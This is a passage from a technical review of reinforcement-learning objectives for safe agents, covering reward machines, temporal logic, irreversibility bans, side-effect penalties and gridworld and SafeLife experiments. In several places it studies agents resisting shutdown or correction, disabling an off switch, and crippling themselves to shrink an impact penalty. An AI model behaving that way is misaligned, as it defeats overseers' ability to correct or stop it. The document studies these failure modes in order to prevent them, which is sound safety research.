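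After up to twenty moves in four directions, there are about 1.5 trillion possible stacks, and a policy that used the whole stack would need an entry for each one at each location in the maze. But the agent only needs to know the last move it has not yet reversed. Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues therefore also study policies that use only the top few items. With one item, there are five possibilities: the four directions and an empty stack. The researchers give a test for whether such a restricted policy can do as well as one that uses the whole stack. If the stack has no maximum size, one must be set before running the test.

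*Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* (2026) defines the reward on the whole run instead. Its tasks include producing some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, the textbook example of a non-regular property.

### What an agent can learn with a guarantee

So far, the designer has known both the ban and the world, but a learning agent usually has to discover the transition probabilities by trial. In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) consider an agent that tries to maximize the probability of satisfying a temporal-logic formula over endless runs. They asked for which formulas such an agent can be guaranteed, with probability at least 1 − δ, to learn a policy that comes within ε of the best achievable probability. The number of trials must not grow faster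 than a polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions.

They prove that this is possible if and only if a fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether a run satisfies the formula. "Never enter the cellar" does not meet this condition, even though it is one of the simplest safety properties and needs no memory.

To see why, imagine a robot that has to press one of two buttons at every step. Usually nothing happens, but with a small probability p, one button opens the way to a garden, where the robot stays for good, and the other drops it into the forbidden cellar. The robot doesn't know which button is which, and it can only guess until it has seen one of them work. It never enters the cellar if it always presses the garden button, but it is certain to end up there eventually if it always presses the other one, however small p is.

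To be right with probability 1 − δ, the robot needs at least log(2δ)/log(1 − p) trials. For δ = 0.05, that is about 230 trials if p is 0.01 and about 23,000 if p is 0.0001. Since p can be arbitrarily small and the robot doesn't know p, no fixed number of trials is enough for every world.

A time limit removes the problem. Suppose the rule is "do not enter the cellar in the first 100 steps" and p is 0.0001. Even a robot that always presses the wrong button has only about a 1 per cent chance of breaking the rule. When p is too small for the robot to notice, the wrong choice makes almost no difference within the time limit. Likewise, the guarantee covers "never enter M twice" for the first 100 steps but not for an endless run. Yang and colleagues prove the positive half of their theorem by adding memory to the state and reducing the problem to one with ordinary rewards over a fixed number of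 steps.

A guarantee is also possible if the agent is told the smallest transition probability in its world. Discounting allows one too, because it makes violations in the distant future count for little. But that guarantee covers only the discounted penalty, so a robot with a near-optimal return may still be certain to enter the cellar eventually. Even with a time limit, the guarantee covers only the learned policy, and the agent may break the rule many times while learning it.

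### Recovering the memory from experience

Sometimes the designer doesn't know what the memory should record, and the agent finds only that the same action in the same state is penalized some of the time. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (Gaon and Brafman, 2019) combines reinforcement learning with algorithms that infer an automaton from examples. The agent stores its histories with the rewards they earned, infers an automaton that separates the rewarded histories from the others, adds the automaton's memory values to the state and continues learning.

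In one version, the inference algorithm selects a history, and the agent tries to produce it to find out whether it earns the reward. Gaon and Brafman prove that this version eventually reaches an optimal policy with probability 1, provided that the reward condition is regular and the agent keeps trying every action in every state with at least some fixed probability. The theorem doesn't limit how long this takes. Inferring automata is much harder without such tests, since no efficient algorithm can do it reliably from arbitrary examples under standard cryptographic assumptions.

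This approach suits bans poorly because the robot has to make second visits to learn that they are forbidden. The reward also does little to help it learn what to remember. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) distinguishes tasks in which the reward marks the steps that change the memory from tasks in which it does not. In the room ban, the first entry changes the memory from 0 to 1 but brings neither reward nor penalty, so the robot gets no sign at the time that this entry matters.

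Learning from old records would avoid new violations, but the records may not show what is prohibited. Murjani and Patel (2026), in *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes*, study when data collected under a fixed policy can distinguish two candidate models. Suppose a second entry brings a penalty in one model but not in the other, and the records come from a robot that never entered twice. Both models give every recorded history the same probability. Murjani and Patel prove that in such a case no amount of data from that policy changes the odds between the models.

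Records that include every memory value may still fail to distinguish two models. The robot in the records may have spent hours in the corridor after its first visit, with the memory at 1, but the models differ only in what happens if it enters again from there. Murjani and Patel's algorithm follows both models in parallel and looks for a reachable situation in which an action the recorded policy takes would lead to different results. If there is none, the records cannot distinguish the models. If the designer allows further actions, the search can also identify an experiment that would distinguish them. An earlier guarantee for learning from records assumes that the data can distinguish such models. This assumption failed in three of Murjani and Patel's four test environments, and in each case adding the experiment that the algorithm identified was enough to make it hold.

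The robot has not tested the room ban by visiting the room a second time. If breaking the ban would cause harm, the owner has a good reason to state it rather than leave the robot to infer it.

### Comparing the formalisms

A reward machine can express everything that a Markov reward can, since a reward machine with a single memory value is a Markov reward. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares reward machines with temporal logic, among 17 ways of specifying an objective. It counts one formalism as at least as expressive as another if, in every environment with finitely many states and actions, the first can produce every ranking of policies that the second can. Reward machines and linear temporal logic can each express rankings that the other cannot.

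Temporal logic has the advantage when any risk that continues forever is unacceptable. Suppose a robot has a 0.001 chance of breaking a ban at every step of an endless run. It will eventually break the ban, so its probability of satisfying the formula is 0, the same as for a robot that breaks the ban immediately. If the chance per step is exactly 0, the probability of satisfying the formula jumps to 1. A reward machine with a discount below 1 cannot produce this jump, because a tiny change in the policy changes the expected return only slightly. With a penalty of 1 for the first violation and γ = 0.9, the robot's expected loss is about 0.01.

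Reward machines have an advantage over formulas when the number of violations matters, because they can penalize each one. A formula is either true or false of a run, so a run with one violation counts as just as bad as a run with five. In a deterministic environment, a formula therefore cannot put three deterministic policies in strict order.

Subramani and colleagues also consider the long-run average reward per step. This measure works poorly for bans with a one-off penalty, because a single penalty doesn't change the average over an endless run.

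| What the ranking has to do | Markov reward on world states | Reward machine | Temporal logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat all runs with at most one visit alike and rank all others below them | impossible | possible | possible |
| Rank no breakage above one, and one above two | possible | possible | impossible |
| Treat a small risk at every step of an endless run as a certain violation | impossible | impossible | possible |
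| Accept every risk up to 5 per cent and no higher risk | impossible | impossible | impossible |

Extra memory doesn't help with the 5 per cent threshold in the last row, because the threshold concerns the probability of a violation across many possible runs, and a record of a single run doesn't contain that probability. Subramani and colleagues show that no function that assigns a number to each complete run can express such a threshold. If avoiding a breakage raises the average value, avoiding it more often raises the average further, so lowering the probability of a breakage below 5 per cent still improves the ranking.

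Their comparison covers only policies that depend on the world state alone, though many of the results also hold for policies that use the history.

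## Irreversible change and what can still be reached

Even a complete record of the past does not always show whether an agent has obeyed the rule "do not cause irreversible change". For example, two houses might each have the corridor H, the room M, a vase and a glue pot. The pot is full in one house and empty in the other, but the robot's state does not include the pot's contents. In either house, a robot in M can try to mend a broken vase, but it succeeds only if there is glue. Each robot rushes into M, breaks the vase, walks back to H and waits. The two histories are identical, but only the robot without glue has caused an irreversible change. The houses differ only in what would happen if the robot tried to mend the vase, which neither robot did, so adding memory to the state would not help tell them apart.

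When the start is fixed and the designer knows the transition probabilities, the designer can work backwards to find the allowed states, those from which the robot can get back to the start. The designer begins with a set containing only the start, (H, intact), adds every state in which some action may lead into the set, and repeats this until there is nothing to add. The same rule allows different states in different settings. Without glue, the robot is allowed in two states, the start and (M, intact), from which it can walk back to the start. With glue, all four states are allowed, because mending leads from (M, broken) to (M, intact), and walking leads from (H, broken) to (M, broken). If there is no glue and the door of M also locks behind the robot, only the start is allowed, so the robot must stay out of M.

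The designer also has to decide how likely a return must be. Suppose mending the vase works with probability 0.9 and otherwise reduces it to dust. The rule as worded doesn't specify whether a 0.9 chance of return is enough.

### A reward for each world but none for all

Skalse and Abate call tasks of this kind modal, because they concern what the agent could do as well as what it does. A modal reward R◇(s, a, τ) depends on the state, the action and the environment's transition function τ. For example, it could be −1 in any state from which the agent cannot reach the start, and 0 otherwise.

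Their Theorem 3 shows that for any modal reward and any single environment, some ordinary Markov reward ranks all policies the same way the modal reward does. It also shows that no single Markov reward does this in every environment, unless the modal reward is "vacuous".

Substituting the known transition function into R◇ leaves a function of the state and action, which proves the first part. The second part follows from the definitions, since "vacuous" means that one ordinary reward gives the right ranking in every environment. The theorem therefore does not show that any particular task lacks such a reward, but the example of the two houses shows that the ban on irreversible change lacks one.

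One robot breaks the vase and never tries to mend it, while another always waits in H. Each robot produces the same runs with the same probabilities whether or not there is glue, so any ordinary reward gives that robot the same expected return in both houses. But the two robots should tie in the house with glue, and the one that breaks the vase should rank lower in the house without it, which no ordinary reward can achieve. The same argument rules out reward machines and every other reward computed only from the history.

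The designer could get around this by including the glue pot's contents in the state and penalizing a broken vase only when the pot is empty. That works for glue, but a missing key or a broken lift would each need another entry in the state.

Skalse and Abate argue that a separate reward for each environment is not good enough. To write it, the designer would have to list the states from which the start is reachable, and reinforcement learning is supposed to work in environments that nobody has mapped. The objection has less force in planning, where the designer supplies a model anyway. They also explain that someone might want a modal rule because an agent trained in a simulator may underestimate some dangers of the real world. If it has learned to stay out of states from which it could quickly reach an unsafe one, it has a margin for such errors.

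They also sketch a way to learn such tasks, which they have not implemented. The agent learns how well it could perform a second task, here returning to the start, while it learns the main one. If V(s′) is the estimated value of the second task in the next state, the reward becomes

R(s, a, s′) × tanh(V(s′))

Since tanh is 0 at 0 and approaches 1 for large values, a step into a state with no way back earns no reward. This works if the task's rewards are positive. If every step has a reward of -1, the tanh factor turns it into 0, and the robot gains by entering a state with no way back. Subtracting a penalty for losing the way back would avoid this.

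### "Always able to return" as a formula

The temporal logics in the previous section are linear, which means that each formula is true or false of a single run. Computation tree logic, or CTL, instead treats the future as a tree that branches wherever more than one thing can happen. Its operators combine a choice of paths with a time. AG means "on every path, at every step", and EF means "on some path, at some step". The rule that the start must always remain reachable is

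AG EF start

Skalse and Abate note that CTL can express such statements but linear temporal logic cannot, because linear formulas concern only what actually happens. A short proof uses two versions of the corridor. In the first, the robot can wait or walk in either place. In the second, the door locks behind it, so once it is in M it can only wait. Every run possible with the lock is also possible without it.

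A linear formula holds in a world if it is true of every run there. The lock only removes runs, so any linear formula that holds without the lock also holds with it. But "the start is always reachable" is true without the lock and false with it, so no linear formula is equivalent to that statement.

The nearest linear formula is "always eventually start", which requires the robot to keep returning to the start. A robot that settles in M with the door open violates the formula, although it could leave at any time.

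A program checks the CTL formula from the inside out. It first marks every state in which EF start is true, using the backward search described above, and then checks whether every state that can occur is marked. To judge a particular robot, the marking must include all the actions available to it, while the second check covers only the runs that its policy can produce. If the marking also used only the robot's own policy, the robot that settles in M would fail here too. Once the states are marked, the rest of the rule is an ordinary condition to avoid the unmarked ones.

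Skalse and Abate point to a probabilistic version of CTL for cases where return is uncertain, as with the unreliable glue. A designer could use it to require, for example, that the robot always has at least a 95 per cent chance of getting back.

### Counting what is lost

A rule that only asks whether the start is reachable treats one broken vase and a hundred broken vases alike. A robot that has already broken one has no further reason to be careful. Krakovna and colleagues designed relative reachability to avoid this. They first define how reachable a state y is from a state x:

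R(x; y) = the highest expected value of γᵣᴺ that any policy achieves

N is the number of steps from x to y, and γᵣ is a discount for reachability. If γᵣ is 1, R(x; y) is the highest probability of ever getting to y. If it is 0.9, a state that the robot can reach for certain in three steps has a reachability of 0.729. The deviation of the present state s from a baseline state s′ is then

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0)

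where |S| is the number of states and the sum runs over every state y. The measure is the average loss of reachability. States that have become easier to reach do not offset the losses.

Let γᵣ be 1 and the baseline be (H, intact). In the corridor without glue, the robot can reach all four states from the baseline, because it can keep rushing into M until the vase breaks. From (M, broken) it can reach only the two states with a broken vase, so the deviation is (1 + 1 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.5. With glue, the robot can still reach all four states from (M, broken), so the deviation is 0. The simpler unreachability measure, 1 − R(s; s′), is 1 without glue and 0 with it.

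Suppose M contains ten vases that the robot can break separately. Each breakage halves the number of states that are still reachable, so after j breakages the relative reachability penalty is 1 − (½)ʲ. The first vase adds 0.5 to the penalty, the second 0.25 and the tenth about 0.001. The penalty is higher for two broken vases than for one, but the robot has less and less reason to spare the remaining vases. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving the states different weights, which could reduce this effect.

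Attainable utility, another deviation measure, replaces the states with a set of auxiliary rewards. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, give the reward for taking action a in state s as

R(s, a) − (λ/n) × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|

There are n auxiliary rewards, and Qᵢ is the highest return the agent could earn from the i-th one after the action in brackets. The penalty is the average change in how well the agent could pursue these other goals, compared with doing nothing, and it counts gains as well as losses.

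If each auxiliary reward pays for keeping one particular vase intact, every breakage adds the same amount. The table compares the three measures for the ten vases, with each attainable value scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and the untouched room as the baseline:

| Vases broken | Unreachability | Relative reachability | Attainable utility, one reward per vase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
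| 2 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.875 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.999 | 1 |

The even steps in the last column depend on the designer choosing auxiliary rewards with vases already in mind. Turner and colleagues mention that earlier work often used random auxiliary rewards instead.

They also give a reason for keeping options open. Suppose the designer's first reward is only a rough guess, and at each step there is a probability p that the agent learns the true one. Until then, the agent does best by maximizing

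(1 − p) × (average reward in s) + p × (average best return from s)

with a discount of (1 − p)γ, where both averages run over the rewards that might turn out to be the true one. This is an ordinary reward on states. But the best return depends on the transition probabilities, so the numbers have to be worked out again for every environment, as Theorem 3 implies.

The options have a weight of p/(1 − p) relative to the immediate reward, or 1/9 if p is 0.1. This weight approaches 0 as p approaches 0, but Turner and colleagues take it to grow without limit. They conclude from this that an agent should be more cautious if it expects the correction later, which does not follow. They also warn that an agent that maximizes its own options may resist correction.

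### What each baseline has to remember

A penalty needs a baseline as well as a deviation measure, and the choice of baseline determines how much of the past the agent must store. Vika compares three baselines. The starting state and the inaction baseline, here called initial inaction, appeared in earlier examples. The third, stepwise inaction, is the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing instead of its last action.

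| Baseline | What the agent must remember | Product states in the corridor over twenty steps | Unwanted incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | the start, unless it is always the same | 4, or 16 if the start varies | to stop other people and natural processes from changing things |
| Initial inaction | the number of steps so far | 84 with a fixed start | to undo the task itself |
| Stepwise inaction | the previous state | 16 | to let delayed harm happen |

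If the starting state is fixed and nothing happens by chance, knowing the time is enough to determine the initial inaction baseline. If a cat might knock over the vase, knowing the time is only enough to determine the probabilities of the possible baseline states. Both inaction baselines also require a model of what happens when the agent does nothing.

Vika suggests two ways to keep the penalty from depending on the time step. The designer can pick one state from the imagined run without the agent and use it as the baseline throughout. Or the agent can receive a single penalty at the start that compares that imagined run with a predicted run of its own policy. The second method requires a model of every action the agent might take, while the first only requires a model of inaction.

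The stepwise baseline is convenient because its penalty depends only on the previous and current states, which makes it a Markov reward on transitions. It also gives the agent no reason to put the rescued vase back on the conveyor belt. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts this baseline because it does not penalize the same action repeatedly or penalize the agent for doing nothing.

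In its simplest form, the stepwise inaction baseline misses delayed effects. If a robot drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole after that step. By the time it breaks, it would have broken even if the robot had done nothing on the last step. Researchers therefore compare two predicted futures, called inaction rollouts, in which the agent does nothing. One starts from the current state and the other from the baseline state. The penalty for dropping the vase then applies immediately, because the vase breaks in only one of the two futures.

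### The red light

Inaction rollouts penalize the agent for a delayed effect when it sets the effect in motion, but they give it no reason to prevent the effect afterwards. In Vika's example, a car has to drive along a straight road to point B, and once it has accelerated, it keeps moving unless it acts. A pedestrian is crossing at a red light further along the road.

Suppose reaching B gives a reward of 20, each step subtracts 1, and harming the pedestrian carries a penalty of 10. No other change is penalized, and there is no discounting. The car accelerates on step 1. If it does nothing more, it hits the pedestrian on step 2 and reaches B on step 3. If it stops on step 2, it can accelerate again when the road is clear and reach B on step 4.

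With the stepwise baseline, the car receives the penalty of 10 on step 1, because the rollout from the moving car ends in a collision and the rollout from the parked car does not. On step 2 the collision is already the default outcome, so the car receives no penalty for letting it happen. Stopping doesn't cancel the earlier penalty. The initial inaction baseline compares the car at every step with a car that never left, so the car receives a penalty of 10 on each step after the collision.

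| | Runs the red light | Stops and then continues |
|---|---|---|
| Stepwise inaction | 20 − 3 − 10 = 7 | 20 − 4 − 10 = 6 |
| Initial inaction | 20 − 3 − 20 = −3 | 20 − 4 = 16 |

Under the stepwise baseline, the car gains nothing by saving the pedestrian and loses time. If the deviation measure also counts improvements, as attainable utility does, stopping receives a further penalty of 10 because it differs from the default by one living pedestrian. This brings its total to −4.

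The agent that leaves the front door open on its way to the shop has the same problem. Once the door is open, the stepwise baseline includes an open door. Shutting the door and stopping the car are both offsetting, and the stepwise baseline removes the incentive for all offsetting. Vika therefore prefers the initial inaction baseline, combined with a state-based task reward that discourages the agent from undoing the finished task.

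Inaction can also be a poor standard of comparison. Krakovna and colleagues imagine an agent driving a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment would cause a crash. Compared with a crash, spilling coffee on the seats doesn't count as a side effect. They suggest a baseline in which the car follows the road, but such a default is hard to define in general. In the comments on Krakovna's post, Alex Turner proposed training a simple policy to represent what normally happens. Another commenter suggested comparing outcomes with the present state. Turner replied that this would give an agent a strong incentive to avoid being shut down, because it is running now and shutdown would be a large change.

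### Agents that restrict themselves

The following example shows why the robot near the red button gained by making itself unable to walk towards it. Suppose the penalty is the change in attainable utility from the starting state, with a discount of 0.9 and one auxiliary reward, which is 1 for pressing the red button. The robot starts seven steps from the red button, where the auxiliary value is 0.9⁷, or about 0.48. On its way to the blue button, it passes within three steps of the red one, where the value is 0.9³, or about 0.73, so the penalty there is about 0.25. If the robot can first switch off its ability to walk towards the red button, for long enough that reaching it would still take seven steps, the penalty at that point is 0.

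An agent is inconsistent over time if it would give up reward now to limit its own later choices. In *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?*, Stuart Armstrong (2020) concludes that impact penalties cause this because they depend on the best the agent could do with its available actions, rather than because the stepwise baseline is reset at every step. Without that dependence, the penalty would be a function of only the previous and present states, even with the stepwise baseline. That is an ordinary reward, and an agent maximizing it has no reason to bind itself. Reachability and attainable utility both include a search for the best policy, so an agent can change its penalty by changing what it is able to do.

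Rohin Shah replied that attainable utility does produce a Markov reward, which normally makes an agent consistent. He thought the inconsistency appears because the robot's way of restricting itself is not in the model. If the designer adds a state variable for whether the robot can walk south, the agent becomes consistent, but its reward then depends on that variable, which nobody wanted.

Armstrong similarly notes that removing an action is almost equivalent to adding a state in which the action has no effect. The robot disables itself under either description. Shah's reply defends the claim that the agent is consistent, but the designer needs a penalty that does not shrink when the robot becomes weaker. One option is to calculate reachability for an unimpaired robot, whatever the actual robot has done to itself. Another is to use other people's abilities, as Klassen and colleagues do in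 their goal-preserving plans.

### Which details have to be restored

An obvious objection to banning irreversible change is that every action is irreversible in some detail. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent can push a box to the right and then push it back, but it ends up on the other side of the box. Even restoring every object takes time, so if the state includes a clock, no run returns to its starting state and the ban forbids every action.

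One reply is to leave some things out of the comparison. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a paper on language-model agents, divides an agent's state into its own context and the outside world. The agent can always return to an earlier context by deleting what came later, but it can only partly undo its effects on the world. The time and computation it has used belong to neither part, because they don't affect decisions about what to undo.

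In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) require designers to declare in advance which effects count. Their tests of Git, a program that keeps the history of a project's files, counted the files and any marks of an unfinished merge, but not the times recorded in Git's index. Small differences can matter even within such a boundary. Creating and then deleting a database table ordinarily restored everything, but if the table numbered its rows automatically, an empty internal table remained. Waghmare and Sufi call an action "restorable" if it can be undone exactly, and "compensable" if a known further action, such as deleting the numbered table, leads to a state that the user accepts as equivalent.

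Relative reachability partly answers this without such a list. Under either inaction baseline, the present state and the baseline state have the same clock time, so earlier times are unreachable from both and add nothing to the penalty. If the baseline is the starting state instead, the passage of time counts as a loss.

Somebody still has to decide which differences matter, as with the heirloom vase and its cheap replacement.

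### Whose abilities count

Whether a change is reversible also depends on who has to reverse it. *Learning the Arrow of Time* (Rahaman, Wolf and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a master of kintsugi, the Japanese art of repairing broken pottery. Broken vases regularly become whole in the master's workshop, but a clumsy robot in the same room could not repair a vase it broke.

For software agents, Waghmare and Sufi define exact restoration by three conditions. There must be a complete record of the earlier state, the person or program responsible must already have permission to write it back, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the changed state. A backup of a private file can satisfy all three, but it cannot undo the file's publication, because readers may still remember the contents after the public copy is deleted. Judging this correctly requires the model's state to include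 what other people know.

The same work shows that restoring the starting state can itself do harm. In one experiment, an agent edited a file and another writer later changed a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy erased the later work in all four test files. A merge that used the saved copy removed only the agent's edit and kept the other writer's paragraph, again in all four. When both edits affected the same line, the merge procedure left the file unchanged. In another case, deleting a database table that an agent had created made the database look exactly as it had at the start, but also deleted a row that someone else had since added.

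A rule that only requires the starting state to remain reachable is therefore too weak where other people are also working. A better rule would require that the agent can still reach the state that would exist now if it had not made its change and everyone else had acted the same way. That state is close to an inaction baseline, and identifying it also requires a model of what others would have done.

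### Tasks that need irreversible steps

Penalties still allow tasks that cannot be done reversibly, such as making the omelette. Sometimes the initial state becomes unreachable whatever the agent does, because the world changes by itself. Turner and colleagues cite irreversible dynamics as one reason that keeping the initial state reachable is often infeasible. Relative reachability with an inaction baseline does not penalize the agent for the loss of options that would have disappeared anyway.

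*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tests a stricter approach on customer-service agents that call software tools. Before each call that would change something, a program searches a hand-written list of tools for a sequence of calls that would undo it. A direct inverse scores up to 1, depending on how confident the list's writer was. A step that only compensates for the change scores less. For example, if undoing a booking incurs a cancellation fee with a loss weight of 0.3, the score is at most 0.7. A step that cannot be undone scores 0. The sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and the program blocks the call if that score is below 0.8.

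This gate raised the mean task reward in 8 of 18 combinations of six language models and three kinds of customer service. With airline customers, four of the six models gained between 0.11 and 0.18, but the two that had done best without a gate got worse, the stronger falling from 0.660 to 0.541. With retail customers, one model fell from 0.455 to 0.213. The gate may prevent mistakes by weak agents but keep strong agents from doing their job. Kang and colleagues caution that the reward does not directly measure prevented harm.

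A rule can require an agent to ask for approval before an irreversible step, instead of always blocking or allowing it. By default, Waghmare and Sufi's tool makes an agent ask a person before any action that cannot be undone exactly. The reachability condition then determines when the person has to decide, and the person can allow a step such as breaking eggs.

### Estimating reversibility from experience

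The exact measure needs a value for every pair of states. An environment described by ten yes-or-no facts has 1,024 states and about a million pairs, and one described by twenty has about a trillion pairs. Krakovna and colleagues accept that exact relative reachability is intractable for anything more complex than a small grid. Even a single pair can be hard to evaluate. Rahaman and colleagues give the example of Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player can push boxes but not pull them, where it can be difficult to tell whether a move is irreversible.

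Krakovna and colleagues suggest averaging over a selection of representative states instead. Attainable utility can use learned estimates of its auxiliary values, and Turner and colleagues report that earlier work applied it in complex environments with a single auxiliary reward. Eysenbach and colleagues train a second policy to return the environment to its initial state. If that policy's expected success drops sharply after an action, the action was probably irreversible.

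Rahaman and colleagues don't need a baseline or a model of inaction. They let an agent act at random and learn a number h(s) for every state that tends to rise as time passes. In one version, the learning process maximizes the average of

h(s′) − h(s) − λ(h(s′) − h(s))²

over all observed steps from s to s′. The squared term stops the values from growing without limit.

The vase shows what this measures. Suppose h depends only on whether the vase is intact or broken, and let D be the difference between the two values. If the recorded runs contain f breakages and g repairs, the best choice is

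D = (f − g) / (2λ(f + g))

Without glue, the vase cannot be repaired, and D is at its maximum of 1/(2λ). If the random agent repairs the vase a third as often as it breaks it, D is half as large. If breakages and repairs are equally common, D is 0. In a workshop that receives broken vases and mends them, D is negative, so the measure treats breaking a vase as a step back in time. Rahaman and colleagues therefore use random behaviour, because an agent acting at random lacks the skill to repair pottery.

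The researchers trained a neural network this way in a seven-by-seven grid with several vases. The value of h stayed level while the agent moved and jumped by a similar amount each time it broke a vase. The network had in effect learned to count broken vases, so the penalty for breaking the tenth would be about the same as for the first. When they added a clock to the state, h also rose steadily with time, but most of the jumps remained visible.

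The agent's reward then falls by β × max(h(s′) − h(s), 0) at each step. Once the network is trained, this penalty is a Markov reward on transitions, fitted to one environment. If glue becomes available later, the penalty stays the same until someone retrains the network. Random behaviour also gives unreliable estimates for states it seldom reaches, and two states with no path between them may get the same value.

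Another drawback of omitting the baseline is that the agent again has a reason to take the vase away from a guest who wants to smash it.

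## Controlled experiments

If a penalty creates a bad incentive, an agent trained on it should behave badly. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in the 2019 version of their paper on relative reachability, using gridworlds, which are small boards on which an agent moves one square at a time. They combined each of the starting-state, inaction and stepwise inaction baselines with unreachability, relative reachability and attainable utility.

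### Nine combinations on a small board

The agents learned by tabular Q-learning, a method that keeps a separate estimate for every action in every state. Each agent trained for 10,000 episodes, and the researchers averaged the results over 20 runs with different random numbers. They scored behaviour with a performance measure that the agents never received, on which 1 means the desired behaviour and 0 means the fault under test.

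In the sushi world, the agent earns 50 for walking to a goal square while a belt carries a dish to a hungry person. It can reach the goal just as quickly whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt. An agent without any penalty scored 0.8, so it mostly left the dish alone. With the starting-state baseline, relative reachability and attainable utility both lowered the score to 0, because they led the agent to knock the dish off, which the unpenalized agent seldom did. Unreachability did no harm here only because the agent could not return to the starting state whatever it did, so the penalty was always at its maximum and made no difference.

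The conveyor-belt vase experiment had a similar result. Without a penalty, the agent scored 0.98, but under most penalties with the inaction baseline, it rescued the vase and then put it back on the belt. Two penalties reliably prevented this because they applied only to changes the agent could not reverse. The agent could return the vase to the belt at any time, so rescuing it incurred no penalty to offset.

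In the third world, a box blocks the agent's way. Pushing it down into a corner is quicker, but the box can never leave the corner. Pushing it to the right takes slightly longer but keeps it movable. Both pushes make the exact starting state unreachable, so they incur the same unreachability penalty, and the agent chose the corner under every baseline.

| Deviation measure | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
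|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability | box in the corner | box in the corner; also puts the vase back if reachability is discounted | box in the corner |
| Relative reachability | takes the sushi | puts the vase back, except in one version | passes all three tests |
| Attainable utility | takes the sushi | puts the vase back, at least some of the time | passes all three tests |

The exception in the middle column is relative reachability without discounting, when it counts only lost options. It failed a fourth test, in which the agent could disable its own off switch. The inaction baseline includes the shutdown, so an agent that stays on has lost no options relative to that baseline. Penalties that also counted gains kept the agent from disabling the switch, though they can discourage useful changes too. Krakovna and colleagues had no results for the stepwise baseline in this test because their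 method for computing inaction rollouts assumed that nothing happens by chance.

Each penalty was tested at eight strengths, and the strength with the best hidden score was kept. The failures are convincing because the penalties that failed did so at all eight strengths. The successes are less convincing because choosing a strength this way requires measuring the hidden score, and a designer who could do that would hardly need the penalty.

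### Rewarding the ability to do the next task

In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues tried rewarding the agent for still being able to complete some future task. The future task is to reach a state drawn at random from all the states in the world. To prevent interference, they compare the agent with an imaginary reference agent that has done nothing so far. If the two would need n and n′ steps to reach the chosen state, and nothing happens by chance, the task is worth

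γ^max(n, n′)

With γ = 0.9, n = 2 and n′ = 5, this is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. The agent gains nothing by being closer to the state than the reference agent. If the person has eaten the sushi in the reference agent's world, future tasks that need the sushi are worth nothing, so the agent has no reason to save it. In deterministic worlds, the method creates the same incentives as relative reachability.

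The tests included the sushi and box worlds, a vase standing on the shortest path, and two puzzles in which boxes block the way to coins. The coins disappear when the agent collects them, so completing the puzzle is itself irreversible. The table gives the average number of faults per episode:

| Reward added to the task reward | Sushi taken | Vase broken | Box in the corner | Two-box puzzle | Three-box puzzle |
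|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Ability to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks without a reference agent, exact | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Future tasks with a reference agent, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Future tasks with a reference agent, neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The reward for being able to return helped only in the vase world, the only one where the agent could avoid the side effect and still get back to the start. When the task required an irreversible step, the agent lost this reward whatever else it did, so it had no reason to avoid other side effects.

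The last row matters most for larger worlds, where exact calculation is impossible. The neural network prevented 88 per cent of the vase breakages but only about 65 per cent of the side effects in the three-box puzzle.

This time, the researchers set the strength of the added reward to the highest value at which the agent still completed its task or, for the neural network, earned at least 90 per cent of the task reward. A designer can follow that rule without knowing which side effects to look for. But the tests left out the conveyor-belt vase environment, where the inaction baseline had led to offsetting a year earlier. The future-task method uses that same baseline, so the tests show that it avoided interference and side effects, but not whether it would avoid offsetting.

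### Attainable utility in SafeLife

SafeLife is a test suite based on Conway's Game of Life, in which the cells of a grid live or die according to how many living neighbours they have. An agent moves around the grid, creating and destroying cells. It might earn rewards for building patterns in marked areas, but it earns nothing for the green patterns that were there from the start, and damage to these is the side effect. A careless step can set off changes that spread for a long time. The worlds have billions of states, compared with dozens in the earlier gridworlds.

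Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, penalized changes in attainable utility using a single auxiliary reward. They let the agent explore at random for 100,000 steps and trained a network to compress its observations into one number, which they used as the auxiliary reward. They therefore never told the agent that green cells matter. The agent then spent a million steps learning to increase this number and 3.9 million steps learning the task with the penalty.

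The researchers compared it with an agent trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard learning algorithm, and no penalty. They also tried a simple penalty on every cell that differed from its starting value.

| Task | Side effects with attainable utility, as a share of PPO's | Task reward compared with PPO | The simple penalty compared with attainable utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | higher | also few side effects, less reward |
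| Remove red cells | about 75% | similar | fewer side effects, less reward |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | lower | fewer side effects, less reward |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher | usually no reward at all |

The simple penalty prevented side effects well in the first three tasks, where nothing changes unless the agent disturbs it. There, as in classical planning, any difference from the starting state is due to the agent. In the fourth task, cells appear by themselves, and the agent with the simple penalty wandered erratically.

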